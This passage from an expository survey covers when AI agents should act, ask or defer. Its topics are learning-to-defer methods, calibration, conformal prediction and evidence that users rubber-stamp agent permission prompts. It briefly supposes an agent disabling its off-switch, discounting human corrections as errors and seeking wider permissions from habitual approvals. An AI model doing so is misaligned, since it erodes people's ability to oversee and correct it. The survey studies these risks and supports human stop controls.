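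An agent's confidence may be misplaced. Suppose the assistant believes that accepting is right with probability 0.95, but the true probability for invitations like this one is 0.6. If the user is wrong 10 percent of the time, the assistant calculates an expected value of 9 for acting and 8.5 for deferring, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5, so it loses 3 by not deferring. If its confidence had been justified, deferring would have lost only 0.5. A designer should therefore make the assistant defer if there is more than a one-in-seven chance that its confidence is misplaced in this way. *Act or Escalate* (2026), a study of when language models hand decisions to people, finds that overconfident models act on predictions they should have handed to a person.

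The agent can also be wrong about the person. Suppose the agent is wrong 15 percent of the time and the person 2 percent of the time, independently. They will disagree on about 16 percent of yes-or-no questions. If the agent treats its own answers as correct, it will conclude that the person is wrong about 16 percent of the time and stop deferring, although the person is far more reliable. An agent with a mistaken idea of what people want is especially likely to see their corrections as errors.

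Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. Making an agent as unsure as possible would therefore make it less useful, even though an overconfident agent is hard to correct.

They also note that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. The game also has only one round. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper leaves repeated exchanges for later work.

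These objections favor keeping some decisions out of the calculation. The Electric Elves users did this when they forbade Friday to take certain actions, regardless of its estimates. The same kind of rule could require an agent to obey every "stop". The agent would sometimes obey a mistaken one, but an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than an agent that can't be stopped.

### Learning when to defer

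Learning-to-defer methods estimate both error rates from data. The usual setting is classification, for example a program that reads X-rays and can pass some of them to a radiologist. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if all errors count equally, the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the program to be right on that case. This is the rule from the table above, applied case by case. If consulting the expert has a cost, the expert's probability of being right must be higher than the program's by at least that cost.

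Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more category that the program can choose. They train it on past cases that include both the correct answer and the expert's answer, and reward deferring when the expert was right. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the best rule.

Training the program first and then comparing its confidence with an estimate of the expert's is simpler than training it together with the deferral rule, but it can waste the program's limited capacity. Suppose the expert is perfect on one group of patients, and a simple program can learn to diagnose only one group well. If the program is trained alone, it will compromise between the groups and may do badly on both. Joint training lets it specialize in the patients the expert finds hard.

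These methods avoid circularity because they need a record of correct answers that doesn't depend on the person's own judgment. Hospitals can sometimes get one from later tests. This is harder for an office assistant, because often the only evidence of whether the user wanted a meeting is what the user said. The assistant could instead use later behavior, such as whether the user deleted the appointment.

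Most of these methods also assume that the expert's accuracy stays the same. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a test in which 197 radiologists cleared about 83 percent of healthy mammograms in the early morning but 72 percent in the late morning. Their own method lets the deferral rule change over time and uses the expert's recent record. In an image-labeling task, with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over a session as real people's did, its accuracy was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points higher than that of a rule that ignored time.

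The system can measure the expert's performance only on the cases it defers, so if it rarely defers, it can't detect that the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues also warn that a system that takes over cases from a tired expert reduces human oversight, which is dangerous if the system is the one making mistakes.

### People check less as questions multiply

Answers get worse through habituation as well as tiredness, because people respond less to something they have seen many times. In a three-week field experiment, 102 students downloaded phone apps and were told to reject any that asked for certain risky permissions, such as deleting their photos. They rejected 87 percent of these apps at the start and 64 percent at the end. The rate fell only to 76 percent among students whose permission warnings kept changing in appearance, but to 55 percent among those who always saw the same design.

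Unimportant messages can make this worse. Experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* show that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, even though people can tell the two apart. The effect is weaker if the warnings look or work differently from the notifications. An assistant that asks trivial and serious questions in the same dialog box may therefore train its user to ignore both.

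The most recent evidence comes from coding agents, many of which ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. Most commands are safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes.

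In a more direct test, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one permission request for a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Even so, a noisily rational human would almost never approve a clearly dangerous command, so the model's assumption that people take more care when the stakes are high looks too optimistic for this kind of question.

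Other evidence supports this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. In *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. An agent might mistake these habitual approvals for growing trust and ask for wider permissions.

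*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. That argument is weak, since it is reasonable to check a reliable source less. The agents may also have improved, which the researchers couldn't measure.

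Some people turn on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script will do.

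In most of this evidence, people err by approving bad actions rather than by blocking good ones. The single error rate e does not distinguish between the two. Asking a person who approves everything gives the same result as letting the agent act alone, except that the questions take time. With stakes of 10 and an agent that is 95 percent sure, a person who catches 13.6 percent of bad actions adds only 0.07 per question. If the same person wrongly blocks even 1 percent of the good actions, that loses 0.095 per question, and deferring does more harm than good.

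### The hidden cost of one more question

If each question makes the user's later answers a little less reliable, asking does more harm than just bothering them. Suppose the stakes are again +10 and −10, and the user is wrong 5 percent of the time on the first question of the day, with the error rate rising by one percentage point with each further question. In the morning, the assistant faces 10 routine decisions, each with a 0.9 probability that acting is right. In the afternoon, it faces 20 difficult ones, each with a probability of 0.6.

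For a routine decision, acting alone is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9 − 10e, so asking gains 1 − 10e. The first question gains 0.5, the second 0.4, and the sixth nothing. An assistant that considers one question at a time will therefore ask five routine questions, for a total gain of 1.5.

But the user then has a 10 percent chance of being wrong on the first difficult question instead of 5 percent, and the error rate stays 5 percentage points higher on every later one. The 20 difficult questions gain 41 in total, instead of the 51 they would have gained if the assistant had asked no routine questions. Each of the five routine questions looked worthwhile on its own, but asking all five caused a net loss of 8.5.

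The hidden cost of a question is

(number of later questions) × (rise in the error rate) × (loss from each error)

which is 20 × 0.01 × 10 = 2 for each routine question, four times the most that any of them could gain. Moving them to the end of the day wouldn't help, because the user would then be wrong 25 percent of the time, and a routine question is worth asking only if e is below 0.1. If all the questions were equally valuable, the assistant could simply ask until the next one was no longer worth it. The damage comes from using up the user's attention on minor questions before the important ones arrive.

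Permission requests show the same effect with a different kind of error. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and would do 1,000 units of harm. By Anthropic's figures, a request is worth about 0.17 units early in a session and 0.05 after 50 requests. If reading and answering a request reduces its value by 0.1, only the early requests are worth making, and an agent that asks about every command will use them on whichever commands come first.

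*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) builds this effect into a deferral method. The method uses a Markov decision process whose state includes the number of cases the person has already handled, much as Friday's state included the number of postponements. The person's accuracy rises at first, as they settle into the task, and then declines. The system learns which cases to pass on to the person, within limits on how many they should handle. On four image datasets, it was more accurate than methods that assume the person's accuracy is constant, whatever share of the cases it passed on.

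The researchers simulated the people in these tests and chose their fatigue curves. In one set, accuracy fell from a peak of 80 to 100 percent to a floor of 40 to 50 percent, and such a steep decline favors a method that plans for it. The model also leaves out recovery within a session, so it can't be used to decide when a break would help.

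## What happens when the agent's confidence or its estimate of user costs is wrong?

An agent that chooses between acting, asking and doing nothing has to estimate the probability that the user has a particular goal and the cost of asking, and either estimate can be wrong. Many errors are harmless because the agent would have made the same choice with the right numbers. Others can do a lot of damage, and two errors together can cancel out or do more harm than they would separately.

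### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. If a calibrated scheduling assistant gives each of 100 messages a 0.8 probability that the user wants an appointment, the user will want one for about 80 of them.

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and actual frequency in each band, weighted by the number of predictions in the band. Suppose an assistant estimates the probability that the user wants an appointment for each of 100 messages. It gives 60 messages a probability of 0.9, and the user wants an appointment for 45 of them, or 75 percent. It gives the other 40 a probability of 0.3, and the user wants an appointment for 12 of them, or 30 percent. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15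 = 0.09. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the result depends on the choice of bands, which can change which of two methods looks better.

Calibrated confidence can be useless. If 30 percent of all messages call for an appointment, an assistant that reports 0.3 every time is perfectly calibrated. In the running example, where the assistant asks when its confidence is between 0.27 and 0.80, it would ask about every message.

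Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates successes from failures. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of success and the outcome, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. An agent that always states a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25.

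### The loss from a wrong probability

Suppose the true goal probability is 0.6. In the running example, asking is then worth 0.75 and acting 0.60. If the assistant reports 0.85, which is above the upper threshold, it acts and loses 0.15. It would lose the same amount if it reported 0.99, but nothing if it reported 0.79, because it would still ask.

Two options are equally good at the threshold between them, and the gap between their lines grows steadily on either side. So when the assistant picks the wrong one of the two,

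loss = (difference in slope) × (distance from the true probability to the threshold)

The line for acting has a slope of 1 and the line for asking has a slope of 0.25, so the loss above is 0.75 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.15. If the true probability had been 0.79, the loss would have been less than 0.01.

Small errors therefore cause very little loss. They change the decision only when the true probability is close to a threshold, where the wrong choice is almost as good as the right one. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the assistant overstates each by 0.05, its average loss is about 0.002 per message. If it overstates each by 0.2, an error four times as large, the average loss is 0.03, about sixteen times as large.

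Higher stakes make the lines steeper. If creating the appointment also sends an acceptance to a client, and an unwanted acceptance has a utility of −2, the threshold for acting rises to about 0.95. An assistant that estimates a probability of 0.97 when the true probability is 0.6 will then act and lose 0.95 in expected utility.

### The loss from wrong costs

An assistant that assumes questions place no burden on the user values asking at 0.8 + 0.2p. This is at least as high as the value of the alternatives at every p, so it always asks. Asking is the right choice at p = 0.5. But at p = 0.95, asking is actually worth 0.84 and acting is worth 0.95, so the assistant loses about 0.11 by asking. At p = 0.05, where it should leave the user alone, it loses about 0.16.

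An assistant that overestimates the cost of asking by a factor of about 2.2 or more never asks. At p = 0.5 it does nothing, which is worth 0.55, or 0.175 less than the 0.725 that asking would have been worth.

These losses are similar in size, so which error does more harm depends on which messages are common. Suppose 80 out of 100 messages have a p of 0.05, 10 have a p of 0.5 and 10 have a p of 0.95. Always asking loses 14.1 in total, while never asking loses 1.75. If many more of the messages were uncertain, never asking could lose more than always asking.

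Errors in probability and cost also interact:

| True p | Assistant's estimate of p | Assistant's estimate of the cost of asking | Choice | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | correct | act | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | zero | ask | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | correct | ask | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | too high | do nothing | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | too high | act | 0.30 |

In the second row, the assistant is overconfident and underestimates how much a question bothers the user, but it still makes the right choice. Correcting only the cost estimate would make the assistant worse. In the last row, the overconfidence alone would do no harm and the wrong cost estimate alone would lose 0.10, but together they lose 0.30 because the assistant makes an appointment the user probably doesn't want.

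### Where the errors come from

An assistant that learns from one person has few examples. Suppose the user wants an appointment for 60 percent of a colleague's messages, so the assistant should ask. After ten messages, there is a one-in-six chance that the user wanted an appointment for at least eight of them. An assistant that relied on the observed share would then reach the threshold for acting. After 100 messages, the chance of a share of at least 80 percent is below 1 in 10,000. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a similar shortage for language-model agents, because each example requires a full run of the agent and a person to judge the result.

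The agent's confidence can also be wrong when conditions differ between training and use. Horvitz first trained LookOut on messages of which half were relevant to the calendar. If only 10 percent of a user's real messages are relevant, the prior odds that a message is relevant are one-ninth of those in the training set. A message that the classifier rates 0.85 likely to be relevant then has a true probability of about 0.39, and with the running example's ratings, acting on it loses 0.31. A designer who knows the real share of relevant messages can correct the probability with Bayes' rule. Horvitz doesn't mention a correction in his paper, though LookOut kept learning from the user's own mail, which may have reduced the error.

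The person who supplies the ratings may also not be the one who bears the harm. Suppose an unwanted acceptance also does 1 unit of harm to the colleague who receives it. At p = 0.85, acting is worth 0.85 by the owner's ratings and asking is worth 0.81, so acting looks better. If the assistant counts the harm to the colleague too, acting is worth only 0.70, which is less than asking. An assistant that had learned its owner's preferences perfectly could still wrongly choose to act.

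Finally, feedback is often one-sided. If 30 percent of the assistant's appointments are unwanted but the user notices and deletes only half of them, the deletion rate is 15 percent. An assistant that treats silence as approval will then estimate its accuracy at 85 percent instead of 70 percent.

When the assistant overestimates p, it gets some evidence of the error, because it acts and the user sometimes objects. An underestimate can last indefinitely, because the assistant may never get any feedback. If it wrongly gives a client's messages a probability of 0.2, it neither acts nor asks, so it gets no answer that could correct the estimate. LookOut partly avoided this by learning from whether users opened the calendar themselves, but it counted only the times they did so within a set period after reading a message. If a user scheduled the meeting an hour later or wrote it on paper, LookOut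 would have learned from the message as if it were irrelevant.

### Lumiere and the Office Assistant

The Office Assistant, the animated paper clip and other characters in Microsoft Office 97, became notorious for unwanted help. It grew out of Horvitz's Lumiere project, but the product left out the part of Lumiere that decided when to interrupt, so its reputation is weak evidence against using probabilities to make that decision.

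The Lumiere researchers began with an experiment in which Excel experts in a separate room watched a user's screen and typed advice that appeared to come from an experimental help system. *The Lumiere Project* reports that the experts could infer users' goals but were typically uncertain about them.

Bad advice did a lot of harm because users took it seriously. They often tried the features it described. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed correctly and gave more advice of the same kind. This is worse than mistaking a user's silence for approval, because the advice itself caused the behavior that seemed to confirm it. With practice, the experts became more cautious and began to phrase their advice conditionally.

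In the Excel prototype, each unprompted offer of help came with a "volume control" for changing the user's threshold, and disappeared after a brief apology if the user ignored it. The product was different in several ways:

| Lumiere prototype for Excel | Office 97 Assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Covered about 40 problems | Covered up to thousands of goals in each application |
| Kept a lasting profile of the user's skills | Kept no profile and did not consider skill |
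| Used patterns of actions over time | Used a few simple, recent actions |
| Combined the user's actions with typed questions | Analyzed actions and questions separately |
| Offered unprompted help when the probability passed the user's threshold | Used Bayesian inference only when the user asked for help |

Microsoft kept the Bayesian models for interpreting requests. In *Lumiere Project*, a page on his own website, Horvitz explains that the Office team added a fairly simple set of rules that brought the Office Assistant character forward with tips. His group worried that this would distract users, and hoped that later versions would use the group's own method for controlling interruptions. He describes the Assistant as based "in spirit" on Lumiere, and Microsoft Research's page for *The Lumiere Project* says the prototypes were the basis for "components of" it.

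Rules that ignore the user's skill and tolerance for interruptions misjudge both whether the user wants help and how much an interruption would bother them. For example, if beginners who pause after searching several menus want help 60 percent of the time and experts only 5 percent, a rule that shows a tip to both is probably wrong for one of them. The Assistant's reputation is therefore weak evidence against Lumiere's method. But we can't conclude that the method would have worked, because Horvitz's accounts report no test of the prototype's unprompted help with ordinary users, and he had a stake in the comparison.

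### How well language models judge themselves

Language models can state a probability, and the best of them do this well on short questions. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked how confident they were in each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105, though one volunteer is weak evidence about people in general. Someone who guessed at random and always said 25 percent would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones from the same family.

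Results are much worse for agents that carry out long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models from late 2025 attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then inspected each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
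| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The agents' confidence estimates were far too high and barely distinguished good solutions from bad ones. Checking confidence partway through a task didn't help much either. GPT's confidence fell during 71 percent of tasks and Claude's during 97 percent, but it fell by similar amounts whether or not the task eventually succeeded. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would have asked almost equally often on successful and failing tasks.

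Newer models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 123 answers to which GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90 percent confidence, its average confidence was 98.5 percent, but 83 percent of the answers were correct. With the original thresholds, this overconfidence would be harmless, because an assistant should act at a probability of either 0.985 or 0.83. With an acceptance to a client at stake, acting at a true probability of 0.83 would lose 0.32.

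The gap between predicted and actual success can be larger for small models. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. On the easier of two test sets, GLM-5.2, the best-calibrated model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, while Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that calibration also depends on the type of tool, and that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, make agents overconfident.

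An overconfident model's estimates may still help identify which tasks are more promising. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 percent chance of resolving. Its estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 conjectures suitable for the test, but it solved 9. Because the model picked the problems itself, it probably favored ones it had overestimated, so the gap may be smaller for a typical problem. Its estimates distinguished solved from unsolved problems with an AUROC of 0.71, much better than in the programming study. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or higher, but only 5 of the other 70.

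Even if an agent's confidence in each step of a long task is calibrated, its confidence in the whole task may not be. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success, and fails if any step fails. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 60 percent, but that is correct only if the steps are independent. If the same misunderstanding would ruin all ten steps, the task succeeds 95 percent of the time. If the failures never coincide, it succeeds only 50 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues also found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

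Most of these tests measure whether an agent expects to succeed, while the goal probability concerns what the user wants. An agent may be certain it can book a flight without knowing which day the user prefers. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had agents separately report their confidence in the next action and their doubt about whether the request was complete. Only doubt about the request triggered a question. In household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details, this improved a combined measure of missed and unnecessary questions by 73 percent over agents that reported a single confidence.

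### Correcting the probability

If an agent is right 60 percent of the time when it reports 0.9 confidence, a designer can treat its 0.9 as 0.6. Platt scaling does this by fitting a smooth curve from stated confidence to how often the agent was right. In the programming study by Kaddour and colleagues, the method reduced GPT's expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01.

But such a curve can't add information. GPT's estimates hardly separated its successes from its failures, so most of the corrected probabilities would be close to the 35 percent average. An assistant using them would make nearly the same choice every time. That may be much better than acting on false confidence, but the assistant still wouldn't know which tasks to ask about.

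Recalibration would be more useful for the conjectures, where the ranking was better, but it would rest on very few cases. The model solved three of the eight problems to which it gave 80 to 89 percent confidence, so its true success rate on such problems could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 69 percent. That range includes the lower threshold in the running example.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the prompt lowered confidence by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so recalibration would have worked better. For Claude and Gemini, it lowered confidence more for bad solutions, which suggests that the agent found real bugs, although the differences could be due to chance.

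Training can improve calibration further. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to state its chance of eventually completing a task, and rewarded it with a version of the Brier score once the outcome was known. On simulated household tasks, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. It could therefore ask for help at the start of a difficult task, but might not notice when an easier one was going wrong.

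### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and uses cases with known answers to choose a cut-off, so that the options kept include the correct one as often as the designer requires. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied this method in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions.

Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

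1. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above the cut-off.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

To set the cut-off for a success rate of 85 percent, the designer could collect 99 situations and label the correct option in each. The designer then sorts the probabilities that the model gave to the correct options, from highest to lowest, and uses the 85th, say 0.08, as the cut-off. If new situations resemble the old ones, the next one is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that its correct option is at or above the cut-off is at least 85 percent.

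If the model's confidence is 0.65 for the plastic bowl and 0.25 for the metal one, both remain possible choices, so the robot asks. If its confidence in the plastic bowl is 0.95, the robot goes ahead without asking.

The guarantee holds however bad the model's probabilities are, because a worse model produces a lower cut-off, which leaves more options and leads to more questions instead of more mistakes. In a kitchen task with one language model, KnowNo asked for help in 67 percent of trials, compared with 81 percent for a simpler method with the same planning success. With GPT-3.5, which was biased toward some answer letters, KnowNo still reached its 85 percent target but asked in 86 percent of trials. In a multi-step food-sorting task, it asked at least once in 92 percent of trials.

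The guarantee also has important conditions:

- New situations must come from the same distribution as the labeled ones. A robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in another.
- The person must answer correctly.
- The robot must be able to carry out the chosen step.
- The success rate is an average. A robot could reach 85 percent by succeeding 95 percent of the time in three kitchens and 55 percent in a fourth.

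Conformal prediction also does not account for costs. It counts a metal bowl in the microwave and an apple in the wrong drawer as equal failures, so the 15 percent failure rate it allows could include the dangerous ones. Choosing a target success rate sets the same tradeoff between mistakes and questions for every decision.

Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can do whatever it chooses. The robot predicts the results of several possible movements and includes "none of the above" as an option. If that is the only option left, it asks a person to show it what to do and learns from the correction. In ambiguous situations, this did 30 percent better than earlier methods without calibration. As in KnowNo, the calibration uses whole sequences of decisions, because each step affects the next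 and so the steps can't be treated as independent cases.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that fewer options pass the cut-off. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into formal logic, consults a second model when several options pass, and asks a person only if more than one option passes both models' cut-offs. But the correct option must then pass both cut-offs too. If each wrongly excludes it 5 percent of the time, together they could exclude it up to 10 percent of the time, so each needs a lower error target.

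### Letting users correct the costs

None of these methods estimates how much a question bothers someone. The simplest solution is to let users adjust the thresholds, as they could in LookOut and the Lumiere prototype. A moderate mistake in setting them does little harm. For example, a user who sets the threshold for acting at 0.90, when their true ratings imply 0.80, loses at most 0.075 on any message.

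A user can also compensate for an overconfident assistant without knowing what is wrong with it. If it makes too many unwanted appointments at a stated confidence of 0.85, they can raise the threshold for acting to 0.95. But if an update later fixes the calibration, the assistant will ask about many messages that it could safely handle alone. Users also notice unwanted help more easily than help they never received, which may lead them to set the threshold too high. And the user's threshold doesn't account for the cost to a colleague who receives a mistaken acceptance.

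An assistant could instead infer costs from behavior. LookOut learned probabilities and timing this way, but its utilities were defaults or the user's own settings. Behavior is ambiguous evidence about costs, because someone who dismisses a question may not want the service or may be busy. Deleting an appointment shows that the user didn't want it, but not how much trouble it caused.

Some choices reveal more about a user's costs. Suppose a user tells the assistant to stop asking about one client's messages and just make the appointments, and the assistant has been right about these messages 90 percent of the time. By the threshold formula, an unnecessary question must bother this user at least one-ninth as much as the extra harm of an unwanted appointment over an unwanted question. This inference holds only if the user knows the 90 percent figure. If they have overlooked some unwanted appointments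 and believe the assistant is nearly always right, the assistant will infer too high a cost of asking. It may then stop asking about other messages and lose the answers that would have revealed the mistake.

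## Can a language model work out whether a question is worth asking?

In Horvitz's model, the designer supplies the possible goals and the ratings in advance. That doesn't work for an assistant that takes requests in ordinary language, because people can want almost anything and answer a question however they like. Several research groups therefore have a language model fill in the missing parts for each request.

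Suppose a user writes, "Set something up with Dana for Thursday." The assistant then goes through these steps:

1. The model lists what the user might mean, here a video call, a lunch or a meeting at the office.
2. It gives each intention a weight, say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.
3. It writes some possible questions, such as "Is Dana coming in person?"
4. It imagines the reply under each intention. A user who wants a video call would say no and the others would say yes, so each reply has a probability of 0.5.
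5. It revises the weights for each imagined reply. After a yes, lunch has a weight of 0.6 and the office meeting 0.4.
6. It scores possible actions against each intention and finds the best action after each reply.

If the right action scores 1 and any other scores 0, acting on the best guess scores 0.5 on average. If the user answers no, the video call is certainly right, and if the user answers yes, lunch is right 60 percent of the time, so the average score rises to 0.8. That is a gain of 0.3, or 0.2 after subtracting a penalty of 0.1 for asking. A better question is "A video call, lunch or a meeting at the office?", which raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.4 after the same penalty. The assistant asks the best question if its gain exceeds the penalty, and otherwise acts.

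The method depends on which intentions the model lists. If all three involve this Thursday, asking which Thursday has no value in the calculation, even if the user meant next week.

The revised weights can also be wrong in a way that inflates the value of questions. Under Bayes' rule, their average over the possible replies equals the present weights, but a language model that re-estimates them after each imagined reply may break this rule. Suppose the assistant considers asking whether Dana prefers tea or coffee, and the model raises the weight on the video call from 0.5 to 0.7 after either reply. The question then seems to be worth 0.2, although the answer is irrelevant.

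### Comparisons with tuned rules

In *Value of Information*, the 2026 paper that criticized hand-tuned cut-offs, Dong, Hu and colleagues tested this procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

- guessing which of 100 animals someone has in mind, for 1 point
- diagnosing a patient with one of 15 conditions, for 10 points
- predicting which of three flights a user would choose, given five earlier choices
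- buying a product in a simulated online shop from a description with details missing

They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needs to, and asking until the model's stated confidence reaches a cut-off. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the cut-off, and used the best of each.

Two tasks show why stakes matter. In both, each question subtracted 0.05 points. In the animal game, the value-of-information method stopped after eight questions, at 55 percent confidence, and guessed correctly. A 90 percent cut-off would have required 17 questions for the same animal. In the diagnosis, the cut-off method stopped after nine questions with the wrong condition. The value-of-information method asked four more questions, because another answer was still worth 0.70 points, and got it right.

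Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best baseline in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points. The largest gain was in Gemini's combined score on the first two tasks, with a penalty of 0.05 points per question. The method scored 5.01, and the best baseline, which always asked five questions, scored 3.65. However, an appendix reports 4.05 for the method in the same setting, and 3.79 for Gemini told to ask when it needed to.

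The abstract attributes the 1.36 gain to a high-cost setting, but the method scored below an alternative at each of the two highest costs. At 0.10 per question it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for the best cut-off, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, against 0 for never asking. An assistant with accurate estimates would on average do at least as well as one that never asks, since it can always choose not to ask. Gemini must therefore have overestimated what its questions were worth.

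Another comparison in the paper shows a larger gap for GPT-4.1, 14.14 against 11.49 for the best confidence cut-off, with a penalty of 0.01 per question. But asking the maximum number of questions every time scored 14.40, higher than both.

The paper doesn't list the 20 conditions. Its tables include five conditions in which a baseline scored higher, three of them by small margins, so the claim holds only if a narrow loss counts as a match. The results on flights are more convincing. GPT-4.1 predicted choices as well when it asked an average of 1.5 questions as when it always asked four.

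These results are reasonable evidence that the procedure can find a sensible number of questions without tuning for each task. Someone still has to decide how heavily to penalize each question, though, so the procedure does have a setting, although the researchers suggest otherwise. In the experiments, the method used the same penalty that the scoring later subtracted, which a real assistant would not know.

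### When the user can correct the result

Sometimes an assistant can learn what the user wants by acting. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, account for this in a method called REVOIR. They model the conversation as a game in which the user and the assistant want the same result, but only the user knows what it is. The assistant can ask or act. In one version its first action ends the game, and in the other the user can correct the assistant, which then tries again.

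Suppose the assistant drafts a video call with Dana, and correcting the draft costs the user 0.1, the same as answering a question. Acting first is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.95, compared with 0.9 for asking first. Every user has to answer the question, but only half would have to correct the draft. In general, acting first is better when

(chance of being wrong) × (cost of a correction + harm done before it) < cost of asking

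If the assistant also sends Dana an invitation, and a mistaken invitation causes 0.3 of harm, the left side rises from 0.05 to 0.2, so the assistant should ask first.

The researchers tested this on ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has several answers because the film has several versions. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR got its best score of 0.553 by asking 5.6 questions per request when its first answer was final. When users could correct it, its best score was 0.569, with 2.4 questions and 1.2 corrections, a total of 3.6. For a method that asked until its uncertainty was low enough, the total rose from 3.9 questions to 11.9 questions and corrections. With the tightest limit on message length, however, REVOIR's total also rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

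The differences in answer quality were small. Llama scored 0.495 without asking anything and 0.619 when it could see the reference answer, so there was little room for the methods to differ. An ordinary agent that alternated between reasoning and acting scored 0.541 when its first answer was final. A majority vote among 20 such attempts scored 0.564, higher than any REVOIR setting, but used more than three times as much computation.

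Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, often answered by listing all the versions of the film and who played Santa in each, and these direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions. The scoring did not penalize length, which favored long answers. Still, covering several interpretations is a sensible alternative to asking when the user only wants information. It is less useful for a calendar, where booking a call, a lunch and a meeting room would create two mistakes if the user wanted only one of them.

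### Household preferences

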